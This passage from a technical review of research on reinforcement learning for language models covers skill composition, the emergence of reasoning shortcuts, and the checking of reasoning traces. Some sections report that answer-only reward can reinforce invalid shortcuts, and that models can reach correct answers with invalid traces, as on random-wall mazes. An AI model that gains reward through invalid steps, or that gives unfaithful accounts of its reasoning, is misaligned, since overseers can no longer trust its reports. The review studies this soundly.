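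Yuan and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct work out the outputs of single functions with the code in the prompt. They kept the correct traces, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so it had to memorize what each named function did. They then split the functions into two sets. They used one set for reinforcement learning and tested the model on combinations of functions from the other, which it had seen only one at a time and only during fine-tuning.

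Reinforcement learning on single functions brought accuracy to about 90% at level 1, but accuracy stayed below 25% at level 2 and near zero at higher levels. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% at level 3 and from 1% to 15% at level 4, although the training problems never nested more than two functions. Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs reached only 15% at level 2, compared with 64% for reinforcement learning.

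Yuan and colleagues repeated the pass@k comparison. At levels 1 and 2, the fine-tuned model caught up as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues had found on ordinary benchmarks. At level 5, the gap grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that the curves cross when models are trained and tested on problems the base model can already solve, because the model can earn reward on these without learning anything new.

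The errors also changed after training on pairs. According to a language model's classification of the level 3 answers, more than half ignored the nesting before this training, and most of the others misread it. Afterward, none ignored it, and the main error was getting a single function wrong.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A model taught the basics of both tasks solved 17% of three-number puzzles, and reinforcement learning on nested string functions alone raised this to 35%. A model given the same training without the Countdown basics failed completely. On four-number puzzles, the model that reached 35% solved only about 6%.

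These results show that the model learned a procedure it could extend to deeper nesting. It is less clear whether the procedure was new to Llama, which had surely seen nested function calls in its pretraining code. Fine-tuning on 116,000 single-function answers may have taught it to stop after one function, and reward may have partly undone this. The high share of answers that ignored the nesting fits this explanation. Testing the original model on nested functions, while showing it their code, would help settle the question.

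### Joining memory and context

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used questions about invented people. The model learned some facts from biographies during fine-tuning and found others only in the prompt. For example, a question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor. The model might have to read the editor's name in the prompt and recall the rest.

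Qwen2.5-1.5B was taught to answer questions that needed only recalled facts and questions that needed only facts in the prompt. On mixed questions, which needed both, it scored 35% when the questions followed familiar chains of relations and 24% when they involved a relation that no training question had used. Fine-tuning directly on 181,000 mixed questions gave 90% on the familiar chains but only 18% on the unfamiliar relations, which suggests that the model had largely memorized the chains.

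GRPO on 12,800 mixed questions then nearly doubled the accuracy of the model that had learned the two skills separately. Models that had learned only one of the skills improved much less. Models fine-tuned on a small share of the mixed questions started at an accuracy similar to that of the two-skill model but gained almost nothing, so starting accuracy alone doesn't predict how much a model will gain from reinforcement learning.

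The separately taught model still outperformed its pre-GRPO version at 512 attempts. On questions it got wrong both before and after GRPO, the average position of its first error shifted from 18.5% of the way through the chain to 71.8%.

Cheng and colleagues call the two taught skills atomic, but both sets of training questions already chained two to five facts. Before reinforcement learning, the model could follow a chain, and it sometimes moved correctly between facts in its memory and facts in the prompt. Reinforcement learning taught it to move between them reliably, including with relations it had never been asked about.

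### Practising the parts or the whole

Practice on single skills doesn't reliably help a model combine them. In *OMEGA*, models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each but mostly failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded the models for combining skills.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of practice on data structures, the ways programs organize stored information. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed problem might then delete the item at position 0, leaving [2, 4, 3], and insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3]. The reward depends only on the final list.

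The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on either single data-structure operations or mixed sequences of insertions and deletions. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences, and worked about as well for single operations as training on those directly. Two other models, from different families, showed the same asymmetry. The contrast was greatest for segment trees, which require the model to build separate branches and merge them. The models were almost perfect on single segment-tree operations, but the accuracy of the one trained only on those soon fell to near zero as the trees grew.

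Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate. A model that gets each operation right 98% of the time completes 20 operations without error only 67% of the time. A long sequence also leads to situations that rarely come up in single-operation practice. But the comparison isn't entirely even, because the model that practised sequences also got more practice at the operations themselves. He and colleagues gave both models the same number of training steps, and each composed problem contains several operations.

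*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also used the string functions, and varied the reinforcement learning tasks while keeping the starting model the same. That model's fine-tuning had already included chains of three functions, but it solved only 4.8% of unseen chains of four. Training it for 300 steps of reinforcement learning on single skills raised this to 14.8%, while 300 steps on chains of three raised it to 42.6%. So even a model already trained on worked combinations benefits far more from reinforcement learning on combinations than on their parts.

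How hard a combination is to learn depends on its shape as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) followed a model as it learned Countdown from reward alone. The model mastered balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deeper, lopsided ones. Among expressions of the same depth, it had persistent trouble with those that have most of their operations in the right-hand operand, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)).

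### Combining ordinary mathematics problems

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, applied the idea to real mathematics training. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 competition problems, it soon solved about 75% of them on every attempt. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from problems it always solves, so they linked pairs of problems to make harder ones.

In their example, one problem is to find the sum of the solutions of |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. Another is to simplify an expression that contains the number 1. In the linked version, X is the sum from the first problem, and Y, defined as 6 less than X, replaces the 1 in the second. The model has to solve the first problem to know what the second one is, but the reward depends only on the second answer.

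Training on linked problems gave higher average scores on six benchmarks than training on the same number of original problems. The gains were 2.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 2.4 for the 8-billion, 3.4 for the 14-billion and 11.5 for the 30-billion. The last figure overstates the benefit of size, because the 30-billion-parameter model scored well below the 14-billion one after training on the original problems.

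The controls suggest that the link itself helps. The smallest model averaged 24.8% with two unlinked problems in one prompt, 28.1% with the original problems, and 30.3% with linked problems. Supplying the first answer in the linked prompt lowered the average to 28.0%. Training on linked pairs also raised the model's accuracy on linked triples from 40% to 69%.

Linking problems may make the reward a somewhat better check on the reasoning. Only 0.43% of the attempts that Xu and colleagues analysed reached the right final answer with a wrong value for the first problem. The reward still doesn't check the steps within either problem. The study also doesn't establish whether reward taught the models to combine problems, because Qwen's pretraining may have included many multi-part problems, and the model already solved 40% of the triples after ordinary training.

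### Whether a model needs to see combinations first

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested combinations, and their result conflicts with that of Yuan and colleagues. They linked their arithmetic problems so that the answer to one part became a number in the next. They fine-tuned some models on examples that included two-part problems and others on single problems only, then trained both groups with GRPO on problems with three to five parts. The models that had seen two-part examples improved substantially, and the others didn't improve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reward extends an existing ability to combine skills but doesn't create one, and they acknowledge the tension with the string-function results.

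| Study | Starting model | Taught before reinforcement learning | Practised with reward | Did combining improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Single problems | Three to five linked problems | No |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Single problems and linked pairs | Three to five linked problems | Yes |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Single functions | Two nested functions | Yes |
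| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Chains of facts from memory or from the prompt | Chains that mix the two | Yes |

The most likely explanation is that Krishnamurthy and colleagues made a larger jump in difficulty. They went from one problem straight to three or more, while Yuan and colleagues went from one function to two. Yuan and colleagues' model also solved 5% of problems with three functions before reinforcement learning began. At that rate, 56% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success. Theorems about learning to combine skills likewise predict that large gaps in difficulty can stall training.

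Guessing could also affect the results. A random string almost never matches the right one, so a reward in the string task is good evidence that the model applied the functions correctly. In the 11-element arithmetic, a model that can't link the parts still earns a reward 9% of the time by guessing, and those rewards reinforce whatever it wrote.

The researchers also taught the skills differently. Llama learned from its own varied traces, whereas the arithmetic models copied a template that ended after one problem. Yuan and colleagues used 50,000 problems for reinforcement learning with no penalty for drift, while the arithmetic models trained on 1,024 problems with a penalty. Model size is a weaker explanation, since Cheng and colleagues succeeded with a model as small as the one that failed at arithmetic.

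Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, agree with Krishnamurthy and colleagues. Their models had to use 119 basic operations to write programs that transform coloured grids. GRPO produced no successful two-step programs in models fine-tuned only on one-step programs. Adding 250 two-step examples to the fine-tuning raised the share of two-step tasks solved within 64 attempts to 33.6%.

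These examples helped only if they needed two steps. Mirroring a grid vertically and then horizontally needs only one, because rotating it by 180 degrees has the same effect. Once a model had learned from good examples, GRPO added 2.1 points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more.

But the grid task requires more than the string task. Yuan and colleagues' problems state which functions to apply and in what order. Ma and Anand's models are given only the grids before and after the change, and have to find the operations. There are 14,161 ordered pairs of 119 operations, so even if many pairs are unusable, a model that hasn't learned how to search will rarely find the right one. Reward could teach a model to carry out a stated combination without teaching it to find one.

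*Primitives and Paths* (November 2026) comes closest to settling the dispute. It uses a task like Yuan and colleagues' and applies the same GRPO procedure to models that were fine-tuned differently. Without composed examples in the fine-tuning, two small Qwen models didn't improve, but one of Google's open Gemma models did. Before GRPO, Gemma had failed all 64 attempts at every test problem, but it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once. These rare successes were apparently enough to start the learning. Adding 300 composed examples to the fine-tuning gave the models some initial successes, and GRPO then improved their accuracy.

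This suggests that composed examples matter mainly because they make early successes more likely, and that a model that occasionally succeeds without them can still learn. This would explain most of the results, but not all. Cheng and colleagues' models had similar starting accuracy but responded very differently to the same reward, so it must also matter whether the early successes come from a procedure that works on other problems or from memorized chains.

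A more decisive experiment would swap the two designs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic model, given no composed examples, would practise linked pairs before longer problems. It would have to report the answer to every part, so that guessing would get three parts right only once in 1,331 attempts. Yuan and colleagues' string model would skip pairs and start with five or six nested functions. If the size of the jump explains the conflict, the arithmetic model should now learn to combine skills and the string model should fail. If the arithmetic model still fails despite some early successes, the next experiment would vary the template by teaching the same skills through the model's own traces.

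## Experiments on problems the starting model almost never solves

The experiments on taught skills suggest that a model needs to succeed occasionally early on before reward can teach it anything. Other researchers have studied what happens when a model almost never succeeds at first. Among them, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, did the most to make their results checkable. They invented a small rewriting language, trained a model only on it, and used a program to classify every step the model wrote.

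### Rewriting words under a length limit

The language has 20 letters and a list of rules for expanding each letter into a short string. If c can expand to ae, then ae can contract back to c. No two rules produce the same string, so a string can contract to only one letter. A 12-layer network, about a hundredth the size of Qwen3-4B, learned the rules from random chains of expansions and contractions in which each step applied a single rule.

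For the reinforcement learning, the researchers took one letter, expanded it several times and had the model contract the resulting word back to that letter. An attempt earned a reward if it ended on the right letter and was well formed, with each step starting from the word the previous step had produced. The reward didn't depend on whether the steps obeyed the rules.

Attempts were limited to 256 tokens. A solution that applies one rule at a time fits within this limit at difficulty 1, but is one step too long at difficulty 2 and two steps too long at difficulty 3. The training problems were 60% difficulty 1, 20% difficulty 2 and 20% difficulty 3, while the test problems went up to difficulty 5.

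The harder problems therefore require shortcuts. Suppose ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a. A model can contract bae in two steps, first to bc and then to a. It can also merge the steps and rewrite bae directly as a, which Abdulsalam and colleagues call a macro contraction. The merged step is valid because the rules together lead from bae to a, although no single rule does. In a parallel contraction, the model applies rules to separate parts of the word at once. For example, dffae becomes bc if dff contracts to b and ae to c.

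Rewriting bae as b, however, drops two letters, which no sequence of these contractions allows. The format check would still accept this step, and the attempt would get full reward if it went on to reach the right letter.

The longer word jaocniqgda, from the paper's sample grammar, takes five single steps to contract to t (jaocn to c, iq to s, gd to j, csj to k and ka to t). A model that does the first two in parallel and merges the next two can contract it in three steps, first to csgda, then to ka, then to t.

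### What the trained model could do

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 10 of 16 test problems at difficulty 1, 3 of 16 at difficulty 2 and 1 of 16 at difficulty 3. It solved none of the 32 problems at difficulties 4 and 5 in a total of 32,768 attempts, so its average success rate on those problems was below about one in 11,000, with 95% confidence. After GRPO, the model solved problems at difficulties 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, although its training had included neither.

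Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the model on the same problems with rejection fine-tuning, using new attempts sampled from the model as training progressed. Performance rose faster at first than with GRPO, then levelled off. GRPO kept improving the model, and its lead was largest on the hardest problems.

The model trained with GRPO first got better at applying single rules. Merged steps began to spread around iteration 5,000 and overtook single steps near iteration 12,500, while parallel steps became common later still. The model found new merges fastest around iteration 10,000, but by the end it was mostly reusing merges from earlier checkpoints. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who found no new reasoning patterns, stopped at 1,000 training steps. Training steps and iterations aren't strictly comparable, but a run of that length would also have missed the spread of merged steps here.

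### Why GRPO drops shortcuts that rejection fine-tuning copies

Both methods led the model to try many shortcuts. Throughout training, a large share of these shortcuts were invalid with rejection fine-tuning, but few were with GRPO. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by working out how GRPO treats any feature of an attempt, such as a particular shortcut.

Suppose n of the G attempts in a group succeed, and the feature appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. The success rate p is then n/G, so GRPO's advantages are √((G−n)/n) for a success and −√(n/(G−n)) for a failure. Adding up the advantages of all the attempts that contain the feature gives

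$$k^+\sqrt{\frac{G-n}{n}} - k^-\sqrt{\frac{n}{G-n}} = \sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

The square root on the right is positive whenever the group contains both successes and failures. The direction of the update therefore depends on the feature's rate among successes minus its rate among failures. (The derivation ignores the penalty on drift, the limit on the size of updates and differences in length between attempts.)

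The table compares three steps that might appear in a group of eight attempts with two successes, where the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58.

| Step | Successes containing it | Failures containing it | Total advantage under GRPO | Share of examples that rejection fine-tuning copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid merged step | 2 of 2 | 1 of 6 | +2.89 | 100% |
| Invalid shortcut that usually fails | 1 of 2 | 4 of 6 | −0.58 | 50% |
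| Invalid shortcut that works | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 | +1.73 | 50% |

GRPO discourages the shortcut that usually fails, even though one successful attempt uses it. Rejection fine-tuning discards the six failures and trains the model to reproduce both successes in full, so it reinforces both invalid shortcuts alike.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The shortcut that usually fails appears in five of the eight attempts but only half of the successes, so a model that imitates the successes will still use it a little less. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that, with unlimited samples and very small updates, rejection fine-tuning pushes the model in the same direction as GRPO, so the difference must come from small groups and repeated copying of a few traces. Removing the negative advantages from GRPO would test whether they cause the difference.

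*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) found a similar gap on a counting task and some evidence for another cause. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher after GRPO than after rejection fine-tuning on the same problems. In one problem set, about a third of the problems were hard for the starting model, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct attempts used for fine-tuning. Rejection fine-tuning on such a set mostly trains the model on easy problems, while GRPO gives rare successes a larger advantage. Refreshing the attempts over three rounds closed about 30% of the gap on another problem set. GRPO didn't widen coverage in this experiment, but it had little room to, because the starting model already solved 98% of the problems tested within 64 attempts.

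The last row of the table matters most for validity. GRPO reinforces an invalid shortcut if the shortcut is more common among successes than among failures, which is much the same condition that Barzilai and colleagues and Wen and colleagues derived. In the rewriting language, an invalid step probably tends to leave a word that no longer contracts to the right letter, so the reward checks the steps fairly well. It works less well when a faulty step often leads to the right answer, as in the logic tasks where accurate models produce few valid traces.

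According to the paper's main text, the prompt contains only the word, but according to its appendix, the prompt also contains the target letter. This discrepancy affects how impressive the result is. If the model could see the target, it could have earned full reward on every problem by rewriting the whole word as that letter in one invalid step, and GRPO would have reinforced this as soon as the model tried it. If the model couldn't see the target, it would have had to guess among 20 letters to do this, so the low rate of invalid steps is less surprising.

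### What pretraining had to supply

Abdulsalam and colleagues could also change what the model had learned before reinforcement learning. When the program that generates the pretraining chains picks the next step, it multiplies the weight of contractions by a setting called ρ. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, all with equal initial weights, the program picks the contraction 25% of the time when ρ is 1 and 57% of the time when ρ is 4. A higher ρ also produces more runs of several contractions in a row.

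With a low ρ, merged and parallel steps never became established during reinforcement learning. With a higher ρ, they appeared earlier and in greater numbers. To test whether the number of contractions or their arrangement mattered, the researchers built another set of chains that had as many contractions as at ρ = 2 but fewer in a row. The model trained on these chains behaved much like the one trained at ρ = 1, so the runs of contractions seem to matter rather than the total number.

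This makes sense because a run of contractions puts bae, bc and a one after another in the text, and merging only requires the model to skip bc. Pretraining never included the skip, but it included everything before and after it. The result fits the findings of Krishnamurthy and colleagues and of Ma and Anand, whose models learned to combine skills only after seeing some worked examples of combining them.

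### Boolean circuits

A model that works with 20 letters could memorize a list of useful merges, so Abdulsalam and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which Qwen3-4B simplifies circuits made of logic gates. In one circuit, the first gate computes B ⊕ B, where ⊕ means "exclusive or" and gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. The second gate applies ⊕ to A and the first gate's output. The plain solution shows that the first gate always outputs 0 and then that the second outputs A. A merged step goes straight from A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) to A.

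The researchers replaced the names of the gates with meaningless tokens and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model what each gate does and how to eliminate one gate at a time. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer, with a limit of 128 tokens. Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model couldn't reuse a merge as a fixed string.

Each level had 40 test circuits. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of them when the plain solution fit within the limit, but it rarely solved circuits whose plain solution was too long, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 at the four harder levels, with 16 attempts per circuit. Each of these solutions used at least one valid merged step. A program checked all the steps with exact Boolean algebra, and none of the correct answers depended on an invalid step.

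The next table shows how well particular merges carried over to the test circuits. X and Y stand for any expression, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The fine-tuning examples demonstrated none of these merges.

| Merged simplification | Required during GRPO | Circuits where the model applied it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
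| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The model applied the third simplification in seven of nine circuits even though no training problem had required it. This is good evidence against memorization, but the transfer is narrow. The first three simplifications all remove a part of the circuit whose value never changes. The fourth depends on a different idea, and the model never used it.

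It is also unclear how new the merges were to Qwen, because its pretraining surely included Boolean algebra. Meaningless tokens replaced the gates' names, but once the model had learned what the tokens did, it could connect them to what it already knew. Fine-tuning on single steps may also have discouraged the model from combining them, as it may have in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Testing the original Qwen3-4B on the same circuits, with readable names, would help to show whether fine-tuning had this effect.

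### Programs that fail every test run

*RL Grokking Recipe* introduces DELTA, a benchmark that tests whether models can learn to write kinds of programs they initially always get wrong. One part, based on the 2010 puzzle game Manufactoria, uses a programming language that the researchers made up. A program receives a robot carrying a strip of coloured tape, removes colours from the front or adds them to the end, and accepts or rejects the robot. In the HAS problems, the program must accept every robot whose tape contains a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red.

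Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the HAS test problems within 128 attempts. GRPO with a reward for passing all the tests did not improve the model, because every attempt earned zero reward. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of tests its program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, but fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test.

Training worked when the researchers used the two rewards in turn, starting with partial credit and then switching to pass-or-fail. After the switch, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The model may still have had some successes to learn from during the plateau, because each step included 768 attempts, and even a success rate of 0.5% would have produced about four successes per step.

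Even with partial credit, the model never wrote a fully correct program for a harder group of problems, where the program has to put a given sequence at the front of the tape. Practice on other problems could replace the warm-up, but only if those problems were related to HAS. Models that had practised matching patterns on the tape went on to master HAS, but models that had practised comparing binary numbers, which was about equally difficult, did not.

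*RL Grokking Recipe* describes this as discovering a new strategy, but its own example suggests that training taught the model to carry out a method it had already proposed, in an unfamiliar language. Before training, the model's failed answer for blue, red, red, red already uses the right method, a state machine, which is a program that keeps track of how much of the sequence it has matched. But the program rejects the robot at the first wrong colour, so a tape with an extra red at the front fails. It also leaves out the keyword that declares each node. After training, the model's program returns to an earlier state when it meets a wrong colour and keeps looking.

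### Partial credit and easier problems

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) also found that partial credit helped. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, which it initially got right in 3.9% of attempts. An answer-only reward raised this to 10.2%, while a reward that also gave credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. The researchers had to know the solution to design the second reward, so it gave the model much of what it would otherwise have had to find by searching. A shortage of successes can't fully explain why the answer-only reward did so badly, because at a 3.9% success rate, 27% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. Another model started with a 3.5% chance of producing a target quotation and learned to produce it nearly every time from pass-or-fail reward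 alone.

Clay and colleagues also trained a version of the model to avoid the right answer until it never gave that answer. Neither reward brought the answer back, although partial credit led the model to recover some of the intermediate results.

Step rewards don't help when the algorithm has to estimate them from successes that never occur. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten points each. The model never succeeded at first. Two methods that score intermediate steps failed, as did one that encourages varied attempts.

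Mixing in graphs with five branches of five points solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. Graphs with only two branches, or with branches of only two points, didn't help, because the model learned tricks that worked only on those graphs. With two branches, for example, it learned to explore two branches and then answer. A mixture of all the sizes worked, so the researchers didn't have to know in advance which size would help. The rewriting experiment had a similar advantage, since 60% of its training problems had plain solutions that fit within the limit.

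Easier problems may help less in ordinary mathematics than in the graph task, where they needed the same procedure as the hard ones. That is much more difficult to arrange for a varied set of mathematics problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it almost never solved, and found that adding easier ones made it solve fewer of the hard ones by the end of training. They think training concentrates on problems that already earn reward, at the expense of the rest. When they included the opening of a human solution in some of the prompts, the model learned to solve more of the hard problems without this help.

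### Hard because of the length limit

In the rewriting and circuit experiments, the starting model may know every step of the plain solution to the harder problems and fail only because it reaches the token limit. It might solve many of them with a higher limit, so its failures don't show that the problems were beyond its ability. Qu and colleagues warn that short limits can make problems look artificially difficult, and that models often learn to compress their reasoning on such problems without exploring much. For this reason, they measured difficulty with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt.

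The limit also directly rewards merging steps, since a model that never merges them can't solve the harder problems. Most mathematics training has no such pressure, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces grew longer. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, found that a limit can affect which strategy a model uses in a less artificial setting. Their model had to find inputs that would make a given string function produce a given output, and it could work backward from the output or guess whole strings. Cutting the limit from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000 made it work backward more often on unfamiliar, harder problems.

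Pang and Wang also found that a model may stop using a learned strategy when problems change. Their original model worked backward in 85% of its traces on problems like those in training, but in fewer than half on three harder sets. Many of its failures came from guessing until it ran out of tokens. When the training set also included functions with only one possible input, the model worked backward nearly twice as often. The rewriting model still used its merges on problems longer than any in its training, but those problems had the same rules.

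### Rarely sampled or absent

None of these results contradicts the support theorem, because a run of failures can't show that a solution's probability was exactly zero. A long run of failures can be likely even when the probability is above zero. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time. It gets all five right in only 0.24% of attempts, so it has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, it will solve the whole problem in 17% of attempts.

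Wang and colleagues tested this by training models only on single operations in four algebraic systems, then giving them chains of two to five operations. The trained models solved 22.6% of the chains that the starting models had failed 128 times, counting a chain as solved if they got it right at least once in eight attempts. Their average success rate on the solved chains was 60%, far too high to be luck. Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, but it is weak evidence of a new strategy because the models may have been using the same method with fewer mistakes.

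*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a similar result on ordinary benchmarks. After training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts also raised pass@256 above the base model's. As with *MATH-Beyond*, chance may account for some of the newly solved problems.

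The rewriting study is stronger evidence of a new strategy because the steps themselves changed. The model learned to write merged steps that its pretraining chains never contained, and a program confirmed that they were valid. These steps are new combinations of known parts. It is less clear whether they were also too rare to sample from the starting model, because the researchers' 1,024 attempts tested whole solutions, which may need several merges each. The starting model could already have used individual merges fairly often on easier problems.

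The sampling settings complicate this further, because during training the model could choose only among its five most likely tokens at each point. A merge that began with the sixth most likely token could not occur until other updates had moved that token into the top five. The researchers could avoid sampling by giving the starting model the word "bae" and calculating the probability that it rewrites the word as "a" in one step. A probability of one in 20 would mean that training had mostly amplified something the model already did, while one in a billion would make it much harder to argue that the shortcut was already there.

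## Whether the steps are valid: checks by programs, provers and judges

In the rewriting and circuit experiments, a program could check every step because the researchers knew all the rules. No program can do this reliably for a solution in ordinary English. Researchers who want to know whether reward improves the reasoning itself therefore invent problems with known rules, have models write their steps in formal logic for a prover to check, or ask another language model to judge. (A prover is software that tests whether a conclusion follows from given premises.)

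### A right answer from the wrong quantity

iGSM, a generator of artificial grade-school word problems, records which quantities each calculation needs. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, illustrate it with a problem about manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut). The number of manatees in each salt marsh is three more than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The model has to say how many organs a salt marsh contains. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 22 + 1 is 0.

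The correct solution gives 18 + 3 = 21 manatees per marsh, and so 21 salivary glands per manatee. Glands and ilea together make 21 + 18 = 39 organs per manatee, which reduces to 16 modulo 23. Multiplying 21 manatees by 16 organs gives 336, which reduces to 14.

A model could instead add the number of manatees to the number of ilea. That sum is also 21 + 18, so every later number is correct, but the number of manatees isn't part of a manatee's organ count. The checking program rejects this step because it checks which quantities a step uses, regardless of their values. It also checks that the arithmetic is correct, that the trace defines each name before using it, and that the last step gives the quantity in the question.

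This standard is strict, because the problem states that the two numbers are equal, so a logician could accept the substitution. That justification doesn't apply when two unrelated quantities happen to have the same value, which is common with only 23 possible values. A problem with 20 quantities has 190 pairs, and about eight would match by chance if the values were evenly spread.

Puduppully and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. Every training solution was valid and had no unnecessary steps. They then tested the model on longer problems.

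| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

This model was trained only to imitate valid solutions, with no reinforcement learning, but it also wrote invalid ones when problems were harder than those it was trained on. The gap between correct answers and valid traces therefore isn't limited to models trained with answer-only reward. Training for twice as long raised the share of correct answers with valid traces on the hardest problems only from 68% to 71%.

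The 31.6% figure covers 750 traces with several kinds of fault. The checker couldn't parse 352 of them, which is a failure of form. Without those, the share would be about 17%. Another 377 had a step that used the wrong quantities. In 234 of these, the step still produced the right value, as in the manatee example. In 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error, and in 20, a wrong value carried through to the end and still matched the answer. The checker attributed none of the 750 failures to arithmetic, so checking only the arithmetic would have missed most of the faulty steps.

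The checker can also pass a trace that combines the right quantities in the wrong way, because it doesn't check which operation the trace uses. Of the 1,735 traces that passed on the hardest problems, 109 led to a wrong answer.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on faulty traces. One model, trained on traces that belonged to other problems, never wrote a valid trace but correctly answered 82% of problems of the usual length. A model trained to answer without any trace did better, at 88%. For another model, they scrambled the opening of each training trace, about a fifth of its tokens. This model was as accurate as the original, with 60.1% on the hardest problems, although none of its traces passed the check. The intact part of each trace probably still contained useful calculations, so a trace can help a model reach the answer without being a valid derivation.

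### Search logs before and after GRPO

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did include reinforcement learning in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example gave a log of A*, a standard search method, before the route. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and repeatedly picks the one that seems to lie on the shortest route. Each log entry either adds a cell to the list or marks one as explored.

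A program replays the model's log and rejects it if an entry refers to a wall, adds a cell that isn't next to the last one explored, or explores a cell that isn't on the list. The log must also reach the goal by the same route the model gives as its answer.

A single mistake invalidates the whole log, so even rare mistakes can produce a low validity rate. When Valmeekam and colleagues tested one model on problems with longer logs than those in training, only 51.8% of its correct routes on the longest problems had valid logs. These problems need logs of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, or roughly 850 entries. If errors were evenly spread, one mistake in about 1,300 entries would produce that rate. The model had learned most of the search procedure but made too many mistakes to carry it out reliably at that length.

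Valmeekam and colleagues then used GRPO to further train two models, one previously trained on mazes without loops and the other on grids with randomly placed walls. The reward depended only on the route, not the log. The last column of the table gives the soundness rate, the share of problems with both a correct answer and a valid trace, calculated from the other two columns.

| Type of maze | GRPO checkpoint | Correct routes | Valid logs among correct routes | Soundness rate |
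|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | 0 | 79.9% | 97.1% | 78% |
| No loops | 70 | 88.9% | 97.9% | 87% |
| No loops | 140 | 89.6% | 98.2% | 88% |
| Random walls | 0 | 56.2% | 81.1% | 46% |
| Random walls | 70 | 82.4% | 65.3% | 54% |
| Random walls | 140 | 89.1% | 43.4% | 39% |

In the mazes without loops, accuracy rose and nearly all the logs stayed valid. In the mazes with random walls, accuracy rose much more, but by the end fewer than half the correct routes had valid logs. The soundness rate improved at first and then fell below its starting point, but accuracy rose steadily, so tracking accuracy alone would have missed the decline.

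The number of possible routes may explain part of the difference. In a maze without loops, only one direct route joins any two cells. A grid with random walls often has many, and the reward accepts any legal route, even one longer than necessary. On these grids, an error in the log is less likely to make the final answer wrong, so the reward discourages such errors less.

Even in the mazes without loops, a model doesn't need a valid log to solve them. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on logs from unrelated mazes. It solved 83.3% of the mazes without loops before GRPO and 99.5% afterward, and none of its logs were valid at either point. GRPO can reinforce only what a model produces, so it had no valid logs to reinforce. The unrelated logs still helped, since a model trained on routes alone solved only 10.0%. In iGSM, by contrast, traces from other problems were worse than no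 trace.

### A weak judge on ordinary mathematics

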